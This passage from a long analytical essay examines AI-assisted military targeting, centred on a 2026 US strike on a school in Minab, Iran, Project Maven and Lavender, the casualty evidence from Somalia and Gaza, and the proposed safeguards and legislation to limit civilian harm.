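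The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Central Command held a symposium on reducing civilian harm at its Tampa headquarters in October 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper had earlier told Congress that the command was focusing on improving its efforts to reduce such harm.

### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found that the United States had not met its duty to take every feasible step to check the target, and said the failure "went beyond negligence". According to the Los Angeles Times, the investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another American attack on the same day were war crimes.

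The Defense Department declined to comment on the mission's report. Asked about the strike, a senior administration official referred to the continuing investigation and repeated that the United States does not target civilians. That doesn't answer the finding on verification, because an attacker with no wish to harm civilians can still fail to check whether a building is a school.

Human Rights Watch had reached a similar conclusion about precautions in March, citing the outdated data. Amnesty International also called the strike unlawful, and said that Iran should move civilians away from military sites where feasible. Cooper reportedly told Congress that the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base, but the only source here for his testimony is a brief account in Yeniçağ, and the satellite pictures show a separate compound. A nearby base could help explain the attackers'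 interest in the area, but it would not make a working school a lawful target.

Whether the strike was a war crime is a harder question. Just Security argued in the spring that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of the Rome Statute's test, which is intentionally attacking civilians. The United States is not a party to the statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Just Security also thought a case against commanders was unlikely to succeed without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification.

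If CNN's later report is accurate, commanders knew that much of their intelligence was old and approved the strikes anyway, which is worse than an unnoticed mistake. They had a warning that records might be wrong, but no known warning that this building was a school. The UN mission's phrase "beyond negligence" would fit a commander who knowingly took that risk, though on Just Security's reading of the Rome Statute, doing so would probably still not amount to intent.

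Just Security considered dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. Proving this against one person could be difficult when one office kept the database, another held the analyst's remarks, and several people approved the strike years later.

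### An investigation without a public report

Three sources told Cohen that, within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that American forces had hit the school. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) notes that on 5 March Reuters reported the preliminary finding that American forces were likely responsible.

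In the third stage, which normally follows a notable strike, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. The Pentagon had not ordered this stage by early July. A US official said a separate investigation had replaced it because the case needed someone outside both Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. That makes some sense, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work.

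Cohen's sources disagreed that the investigation ruled out the third stage. The agency's analysts could have provided evidence without deciding who was at fault. The sources also said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, even though that information could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the strikes on Iran continued. If other entries had the same defect, that was a reason to share the findings quickly, at least inside the military.

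The general leading the investigation submitted his findings to Central Command in April. The US official said the command then needed to investigate further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Officials told Bloomberg that the work had been nearly complete for several months. In July, Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week, and Kaine asked Hegseth what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target and what must happen after they report them.

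In October, sources told Bloomberg that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report back until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing and there were no updates. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. By 22 November the Pentagon had not publicly explained the strike, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site summarising an article in The Atlantic.

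## Does faster targeting reduce or increase harm to civilians?

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the war, or over 340 a day, according to a White House count reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Missiles hit the school in Minab on the first day. One disaster can't show whether fast, software-assisted targeting harms more civilians than slower targeting, since staff working by hand also chose the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target. The answer depends on what the same armies would have done without the software, and the two sides tend to make different assumptions about that.

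### The case for speed

Supporters claim that software puts more of the relevant information in front of the analyst. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and that Maven combines them on one screen. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said the tools let leaders "cut through the noise". An analyst who sees a photograph, a phone record and a no-strike entry side by side is more likely to notice that they conflict. But the screen shows only what somebody has connected to it, and nobody had connected the remarks about the Minab school. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, adds that these systems can produce more data than people can process, so people may miss an important fact even when it is on the screen.

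The Israeli military told The Washington Post that better information makes targeting more accurate. Palantir makes a similar claim about Maven, but neither organization has published measurements to support its claim. Marcus writes in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will know whether AI helps or hurts until militaries study collateral damage empirically.

A strike can hit the right man and still kill his family. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* summarises an investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism into 884 air operations. The investigators found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Forces may find it easier to locate a target at night because he is at home, but his children are there too. Better information about where he sleeps could therefore reduce mistaken identifications but increase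 civilian deaths.

Another argument is that staff can spend the time they save on checking targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues list greater speed and efficiency among the features that might bring humanitarian as well as military advantages. If software cuts an hour of searching to five minutes, an analyst could use the other 55 to look for a second source or find out who lives next to the target. The commander decides whether the analyst gets that time. Cooper said the purpose was to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and American officials told the public that speed stopped Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. Those are sound military reasons for speed, but a commander who acts on them will use the saved time for the next attack.

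Blaise Misztal argues that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, "the shorter a war is going to be", with fewer casualties. This may be the best argument for speed, because ground fighting, hunger and disease kill more people with every extra week. Ending a war a month early could save more civilians than the additional strikes kill. But an air force that bombs five times as many targets a day carries out fewer strikes in total only if the war lasts less than a fifth as long.

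Gaza fits Misztal's argument poorly. The war there had already lasted 14 months when the Post published its investigation, and refilling the target bank with software had helped the military keep bombing. An army that runs out of targets has to pause and consider what further bombing would achieve. Somalia is a weaker counterexample, because the American strikes there were spread over years and Misztal was talking about a rapid campaign. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports 219 strikes in Donald Trump's first term and 190 so far in his second, while the armed group al-Shabaab still controls large areas.

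### The case against speed

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Post that Israel had lowered its threshold for civilian casualties. He expected the lower threshold, combined with faster systems of doubtful accuracy, to cause more deaths than people had imagined.

Critics argue first that more recommendations lead to more strikes. According to Klare, Maven can review the damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes, so a commander never has to wait for one. The Israeli historian Adam Raz calculated that Israel hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing of Gaza. That pace can't have lasted, because it would mean 2,880 targets a day, and the average in the first four weeks of the war was roughly 400.

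But more recommendations don't always lead to more strikes, because aircraft and munitions also limit the number of strikes. Suppose a commander has 100 bombs. With 1,000 suggested targets instead of 100, he can pick the most important ones and those furthest from any houses. Software that lengthened the list would then reduce harm. The critics' argument holds only where targets are scarcer than bombs, as they seem to have been in Gaza.

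The next claim is that the added targets tend to have less military value, as low-level militants did in Gaza. Proportionality requires a commander to accept fewer civilian deaths when a target is less valuable, but in Gaza the limit on civilian deaths in strikes on low-level militants rose.

A longer list doesn't always mean worse targets. The White House count for Iran included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. These were about 38% of the total, and many would be important in any war. A radar that software finds on the third day may matter as much as one that analysts found years ago. But the categories come from the government that chose the targets. It said all of them were legitimate, while The New York Times and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian sites.

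Critics also argue that errors grow with volume. Hehir warns that people find it harder to detect and correct errors as systems work faster, and that one false assessment could become a recommendation and be approved in seconds. An analyst who mistakes a flour store for an ammunition depot usually gets one file wrong, but software can repeat the mistake for every similar building in the country. Once somebody notices, though, developers may be able to correct all those files at once. The total number of errors also needn't grow if the error rate falls fast enough.

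### How both sides can be right

Imagine that a military carries out 100 strikes and 10% of them hit the wrong target. It then adopts software that halves the error rate to 5%, and increases its strikes to 1,000. Assume also that a mistaken strike kills four civilians on average, and that a strike on the intended target kills one bystander in every two attacks. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Before the software | With the software |
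|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% |
| Mistaken strikes | 10 | 50 |
| Civilians killed in mistaken strikes | 40 | 200 |
| Bystanders killed in correct strikes | 45 | 475 |
| All civilians killed | 85 | 675 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The military could truthfully announce that it had halved its error rate and reduced civilian deaths per strike by a fifth, but its critics would also be right that it was making five times as many mistakes and killing almost eight times as many civilians. To keep the number of mistaken strikes at ten, it would have had to cut the error rate to 1%. More generally, a military that halves its error rate will still make more mistakes than before if it more than doubles its strikes.

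In this example, 430 of the 590 additional deaths occur in strikes that hit what the officers meant to hit. Even perfect identification would not prevent those deaths. Reducing them would take a different decision, such as using a smaller bomb, waiting until the street is empty or leaving a minor target alone.

Whether the software did harm depends on how many strikes the military would have carried out without it, which the table doesn't show. If the military would have carried out 1,000 strikes anyway, its old methods would have produced 100 mistakes, so the software prevented 50. If it would have stopped at 100 strikes for lack of targets, the software led to 40 more mistakes. Defenders of faster targeting usually assume the first case, and critics usually assume the second.

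The answer could differ between wars. Many Israeli strikes on junior fighters probably depended on software. American planners, by contrast, already had thousands of Iranian sites on file and might have attacked many of them without Maven, but more slowly.

Marcus thinks the biggest problem in Gaza may have been the decision to tolerate so many civilian casualties rather than the algorithms. He compares using the algorithms to picking targets by rolling dice, where nobody would blame the dice. The comparison is right about responsibility, but it doesn't show whether the algorithms increased the harm, because dice don't make it possible to attack ten times as many people.

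### The Somalia analysis

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find an effect in real casualty data. It compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there. The Intercept published the article on 18 November 2026 with Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm and has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007.

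According to Airwars' version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017, a date taken from Katrina Manson's book on the project. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, except for the last row, which is calculated from the other rows.

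| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths rose by 54. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. The deaths from additional strikes fit the argument about volume, but the higher toll per strike counts against the claim that Maven made each strike safer.

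The second part is also less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in four even if the risk per strike had not changed. The death counts are even less certain, because a few strikes can account for most of the deaths. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes two attacks in Yemen in 2025. One such strike in Somalia during the earlier period would have reversed the comparison.

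Shabibi relied on Airwars' records because the official ones were so poor. In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported, and called this its first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia. Al Jazeera's article says the command has confirmed only six civilian deaths, while Airwars estimates up to 170. Airwars' own counts depend on local reports, so closer attention from journalists after 2017 could also have raised them.

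### What else changed in Somalia

Maven arrived during a series of policy changes. In March 2017, Trump declared part of southern Somalia an area of active hostilities. Good Morning America explained that in such areas the military needed only "reasonable certainty" that a strike would not hurt civilians, instead of the "near certainty" still required elsewhere. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported strikes increased dramatically after the declaration. Bot Mutiny cites Shabibi as noting that the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military relied more on private contractors.

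It is hard to say how far the standard for civilian harm fell in practice. Airwars reported that General Thomas Waldhauser, who led Africa Command, said he would keep the near-certainty rule even though he no longer had to. The new American drone rules of autumn 2017 also formally kept it, but Human Rights Watch (2017) had found that American forces didn't always follow it even under Barack Obama. In December 2017, the month Maven arrived, the Pentagon was planning to exempt Somalia from the rule, according to officials quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The newspaper added that the exemption might change little there.

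The timing matters as much as the wording. About eight of the 24 months in the "before" period fell after the March 2017 declaration, so that period mixes two sets of rules. It may also hide an earlier rise. The War Horse, an American news site that covers the military, gives Airwars' count for 2016 as 19 strikes. If both counts use the same definition, that leaves about 45 strikes for the rest of the "before" period, nearly all of it in 2017. Strikes would then have more than doubled before Maven arrived, and risen more slowly afterwards, to an average of about 76 a year. (The Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, to protect African troops as well as Americans.)

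The choice of Somalia may also have affected the result. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts. If the military tried out new software where supervision was already loose, harm might have risen there even without the software.

The analysis therefore shows no sign that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, though looser rules could have hidden a benefit. It also doesn't establish that AI increased harm. The Intercept's headline is accurate about the order of events, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about cause. Shabibi himself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

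The article's strongest evidence about cause is a single case from Syria. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press when the attack hit their vehicle. His friends were killed, he said, and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

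If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person wrongly judged the people in it to be a threat. But without Maven, the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed. Maven may also have spotted civilians elsewhere in time for someone to call off an attack, and Airwars would probably have had nothing to record in such a case.

### The comparison that would settle it

To separate the effect of software from that of looser rules, researchers would need strikes of four kinds. The table shows invented rates of civilian harm, chosen to reproduce roughly the change in Somalia:

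| Share of strikes that harm civilians | Stricter rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 14% | 25% |
| With software | 11% | 20% |

The software reduces harm by about a fifth under either set of rules, but harm still rises from 14% to 20% between the period before both changes and the period after them. Someone who compared only those two periods might attribute the rise to the software. With different numbers in the two cells that this comparison leaves out, the software could account for the entire rise. The Somali data can't fill those cells because there is no period with Maven and the old rules.

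A better study would compare units that had the software with units that didn't have it yet, in the same months and under the same rules. It would have to control for the kind of target, the time of day and how crowded the area was, because commanders might use the software mainly for difficult cases. Researchers would also have to count strikes and total deaths as well as harm per strike, or they would miss any effect on the number of strikes. Iraq and Syria wouldn't work as a comparison group for Somalia, since Manson reports that Maven arrived in all three in the same month. Yemen might, because Trump loosened the rules in parts of that country too, but only if the Pentagon disclosed whether its strikes there used Maven.

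Airwars can collect the dates and places of strikes and reports of deaths, but only the military can add which software contributed to a strike, which rules applied, who approved it and which proposed strikes officers rejected. Shabibi writes that the number of strikes Maven supported remains classified. The Pentagon has a plausible reason to keep individual cases secret, since an enemy who knew how the software had found him could learn to hide from it, but annual totals would reveal much less.

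Some of the data needed to answer this question may not exist. A US strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. An American official said publicly at the time that the military was using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats", according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, an Independent article reposted by Newswav. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, the military can't measure the software's effect on civilians and has no basis for claiming that it protects them.

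The comparison is also getting harder to make. Brian Hudson's *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so there are hardly any strikes without it to compare them with. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that in 2025 Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for Somalia, where it counted at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November.

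## Which safeguards hold when commanders want speed

A check doesn't protect civilians if the people who want a fast strike can skip or weaken it. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly cut the number of sources needed to support a Lavender prediction. In Iran, American commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings about old intelligence, and Central Command reportedly planned its strikes without consulting its civilian-harm staff.

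A *blocking* safeguard stops a target from advancing until someone has met a condition. For example, software might refuse to let planners select an entry whose evidence is past its expiry date, or a second approver who doesn't work for the commander might have to agree. A chief of staff can still rewrite the rule, and an administrator can reset the date, but someone with that power has to decide to do so. Busy staff can't just click past the check.

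None of the main proposals would clearly have prevented both the reported changes in Gaza and the strike on the school in Minab:

| Safeguard | Who could set it aside | Reported changes in Gaza | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about old evidence | Whoever sees it | Little effect | Commanders reportedly bypassed it |
| Expiry date that blocks selection | Whoever controls the dates | Little effect, because most suggestions were new | Would probably have stopped the strike, if only a new observation could renew an entry |
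| Second approver outside the chain of command | Someone above both officers | Could have refused targets based on Lavender alone | Little effect without fresh evidence |
| Provenance labels | Anyone who ignores them | Would have shown missing or copied evidence | Would have shown how old the evidence was |
| Linked databases | Whoever settles a conflict between records | No effect | Would have put the 2019 remarks in front of reviewers |
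| Limit on files per reviewer | Whoever sets the limit | Would have slowed strikes on junior fighters | Little effect without new imagery |
| Random audit | Whoever decides what follows from it | Staff did one, and the army then relied on Lavender more | Unlikely to have picked that building |
| Log of overrides | Nobody, if the software writes it automatically | Would have shown who lowered the standard | Would have shown who bypassed the warnings |

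### Expiry dates and second approvers

American rules already include a kind of expiry date, since each command limits how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. The school still reached the strike list because, according to Kaine, reviewers kept revalidating it. If the approval alone had expired, they would probably have renewed it.

The time limit therefore has to run from the newest observation of the site, and only a newer observation should reset it. If the imagery was seven years old, as The New York Times reported, a two-year limit would have blocked the building as a target long before 2026. To unblock it, an analyst would have needed a new picture, which would very probably have shown the football pitch that was already visible in 2018. The analyst would also have had to ask what the building was for, because confirming only that it was still standing would have reset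 the limit without correcting the mistake.

In peacetime, analysts have time for these checks. With a two-year limit and 10,000 fixed sites, they would have to check 5,000 a year. At an assumed 30 minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, or a little more than one full-time job.

A second approver is outside the chain of command if the commander can't give that person orders or affect their career. The American intelligence agencies that vet targets come close to providing this check, but a commander may attack a target they have voted against. Their vote would be a blocking safeguard if it were a veto. In Gaza, someone with a veto could have rejected a man as a target when only Lavender had marked him. Opposing the rule that allowed up to 20 civilian deaths per strike would have been harder, because the military's leadership had set it and the approver would have had to declare the order unlawful.

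At Minab, a second approver who read the same file would probably have made the same mistake. Catching it would have required the power and the time to order a satellite picture or question the analysts.

### Labels, links, limits, audits and logs

If every finding carried a label giving its origin and date, software could enforce a two-source rule by counting findings with the same origin as one source. Two agencies' reports based on one informant's story would then count once. But labels can't help once a commander has decided that one source, or none, is enough.

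A link between the main American database and the tool that held the 2019 remarks would have put the analyst's doubts beside the official record. But links can also spread errors, as when staff copied the Chinese embassy's old address from one database to another. A safer system would show both versions, with their dates and authors, and block the target until an analyst resolves the conflict.

Limiting the number of files would give reviewers time to check each one properly. At 30 minutes a file, the software would send a reviewer up to 16 in an eight-hour shift and hold back the rest. The limit would not ensure proper checks, because the reviewer could still spend only 20 seconds on each file.

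In an audit, independent staff re-examine a random sample of approved targets. If 50 of 1,000 approved targets are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If only five are wrong, the chance falls to about 23%. An audit can therefore usually detect a bad procedure, but it will probably miss a single misidentified school. A military also has to decide in advance what it will do if the result is bad. Israeli staff reportedly found that 10% of a sample from Lavender were wrong, and the army then approved wider use. If the army had committed beforehand to stop at an error rate of, say, 2%, the same sample would have halted the process.

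A log of overrides records who overrode a warning, for which target and why. It makes the most difference if officers must give a separate reason for each override. At two minutes each, 1,000 overrides would take 33 hours, while overriding the whole list with one button would take a second and record almost nothing about any particular building. For the log to make a difference, officers must also expect someone outside their command to read it.

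### Software that rereads the intelligence

After the Minab strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. It looks for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times published. The person said the feature had already caught some anomalies, but not how many or how serious they were. There is no public figure for how often it raises false alarms.

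This feature might have saved the school if it had access to the analyst's remarks, a public map or the later imagery, any of which could have revealed a conflict with the main record. It would have found no conflict if it had only the main record and supporting files that repeated the same classification.

Using one model to check another has the same weakness as using a second source that copies the first. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 entries are out of date. A checking model that catches 80% of errors would miss ten. But if the only evidence of change for 40 of those entries is in a database that neither model can access, the checker can catch only eight of the other ten, leaving 42 errors. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 good entries, staff receive 103 alerts, of which 95 are false. After a few days, many people would dismiss the alerts without checking them.

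A different model from another company would help with errors that come from the first model's design, but not with missing evidence. There is also a danger that staff will again expect Maven to catch everything. The source described the feature as flagging problems, and no public evidence shows that it stops anyone from selecting the target.

### A dial for the commander's risk tolerance

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose varying the amount of human checking from target to target. They wrote their paper, *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, at the US Army War College in about 2022.

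The paper's controller uses two numbers from 0 to 100. One is the algorithm's confidence that it has found, for example, a tank. The other is the risk tolerance the commander sets with a dial. The controller classes each number as low, moderate or high, and a number near a boundary belongs partly to two classes. In the paper's example, a tolerance of 33 is half low and half moderate, while a confidence of 66 is half moderate and half high. Four combinations of classes therefore apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

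The designer scores every combination 0 for minimum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. Suppose these four score 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.5. The weighted average is 0.5, which means moderate involvement. An average below 0.25 would mean minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 would mean maximum.

A person makes the final decision to fire at every level of human oversight. At the maximum level, a person also verifies the software's output at every step. At the moderate level, a person steps in when the algorithm's confidence or the estimated risk of unintended harm fails to meet a strict threshold. At the minimum level, the software handles everything until an officer decides whether to fire.

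The proposal makes good use of scarce analysts by sending them to the software's most uncertain detections. Lowrance and his colleagues also want analysts to spot-check imagery without cues from the software, because nobody can otherwise find the targets it missed. They had not tested the design, and they suggested experiments as the next step.

A dial that lets commanders accept more risk can remove checks when they want speed. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to be cautious in a crowded city and to accept more risk when enemy troops are about to overrun friendly ones. But a commander under orders to hit 1,000 targets in a day could turn up the dial for all of them. In Gaza, commanders who accepted Lavender's output with little checking would presumably have set such a dial high.

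The confidence score also might not reflect how a building is used. An algorithm could be 99% sure that an image shows a two-storey building without detecting that it is now a school. Minab entered the process through an old database record, so a high score for recognising the building would not have shown its current use. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms make mistakes when pictures don't resemble their training data. A safer version would set a minimum level of human checking for buildings in towns and prevent commanders from lowering it.

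### Targets that move and buildings that don't

Delay can let a mobile target escape. Lowrance and colleagues write that staff usually plan targets 24 to 96 hours ahead, and that an advanced enemy's vehicles will probably have moved by then. They expect thousands of targets a day in a major war, so a missile launcher could fire before anyone opened its file.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired American air force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be much use against an opponent such as China. The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan claimed that its methods would also suit a war on that scale. The United States has not fought such a war since the plan appeared, so neither view has been properly tested.

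The objection is much weaker for fixed buildings, which staff can check before a war and which will still be there the next day. Waiting can still endanger the attackers as well as lose them surprise, because a fixed radar can guide missiles against their aircraft in the meantime. That danger is a good reason to check the radar first, but it doesn't justify striking an unchecked building in a naval compound.

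Central Command's staff checked mobile and dangerous targets first, but nothing prevented planners from selecting fixed sites that the staff had not yet checked. A military could block planners from selecting buildings whose entries are old, and require someone to watch a vehicle live before it is attacked.

Strikes on people at home are a mixed case. The targeted person may leave within the hour, but the house is fixed, so staff can find out beforehand who lives there. In Gaza they would have had to check again shortly before the strike, because displaced families kept moving into other people's homes.

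### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, and its latest public text appears to be *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It mostly doesn't cover software such as Maven, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It does cover a weapon whose software points out possible targets to an operator or ranks targets already selected. It therefore applies to an armed drone that outlines vehicles on its operator's screen, but probably not to a headquarters program that ranks entries in a target bank before anyone has chosen a weapon.

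The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes equipment related to the weapon, so a lawyer could argue that Maven becomes part of the system when it passes a target to a launcher.

Even if Maven counted, it would not need the senior review that many autonomous weapons need, because the directive exempts systems that leave the choice of target to an operator. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment", but in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the policy calls it a myth that it requires a human in the loop for each use of force.

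It requires the controls to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. This would have been useful before Minab. Some Central Command staff reportedly thought Maven was checking for stale intelligence, a misunderstanding that the requirement should prevent.

A new version of the directive may change its scope. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as an order to adopt AI faster while keeping fielded systems controllable and lines of accountability clear.

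Officials and senators from both parties agreed that the policy had fallen behind. Navy Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Republican senator Joni Ernst said the directive was not designed for how quickly the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. They may want different updates. Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent attacks on American troops, including those caused by faulty targeting recommendations, and questioned whether 90 days was long enough for adequate analysis.

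The Pentagon has also revised its targeting manual, but the 2018 edition is the last one available to the public. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a version approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them under current practice. The new manual warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

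### What remains of the American civilian-harm policy

The policy survives mainly in law and on paper. Congress requires the Pentagon to have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine. A defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Trump administration has tried to close it but needs Congress to change the law. The April manual also has new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called one of its key updates.

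But most of the staff who did this work are gone, and commanders can still choose whether to consult the rest. To make the review binding, the Pentagon would have to require the team's agreement before a building in a populated area could go on a strike list. It would also need to restore the staff, because if a single person at Central Command had to approve 1,000 targets, commanders would soon have a persuasive case for a waiver.

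### The September hearing and the bills in Congress

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting tools. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir. Oliverio reported that the witnesses warned about relying on human approval. The commission can publicise this warning but cannot pass legislation, so the warning has no legal force.

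Human Rights Watch's June briefing, *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), draws on its research on Israel's digital tools and more than a decade of work on weapons that remove meaningful human control. A week after the hearing, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defence officials out of concern that the Pentagon had put adoption ahead of governance, and that this may have led to faulty operations.

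Commanders are responsible for their decisions to attack, but Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, found no explicit legal limit on where they can use AI in the steps before those decisions. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". People approved the strike at Minab, so a law that required only human decisions would have changed nothing there.

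Several bills go further, at least in places:

- The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change".
- Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would require the Pentagon to keep records of how it selected targets and to review AI systems again after significant changes. Staff could report safety concerns confidentially or anonymously.
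- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI.
- Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation.

MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes the three senators' proposals. Schiff's is the most relevant to target banks, because investigators could use its records to find out who approved a target and on what evidence. However, it applies to uses of force that involve autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons with AI, so whether it covers a target list from Maven could depend on the same definitions as the directive. Its reporting channels might protect a worried analyst, but they wouldn't necessarily lead to corrections in the database. Slotkin's bill addresses machines that attack on their own, which neither Lavender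 nor Maven reportedly did.

Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) also conclude in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals leave important gaps. None of the provisions described here would set a maximum age for evidence or require commanders to consult civilian-harm staff.

### Human review outside the United States

The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2019 that people must keep control and judgement over decisions that put lives at risk, including decisions informed by software. Its 2021 call for new binding rules covered only autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, but the resolution isn't binding and doesn't define an adequate human check.

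NATO's members adopted principles in 2021 that call for clear human responsibility and for AI whose workings people can trace and understand. The alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so it now has to apply those principles to targeting software. Britain's defence ministry committed in 2022 to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The phrase allows different checks for a moving launcher and an old building, but leaves commanders to decide how much checking each target needs.
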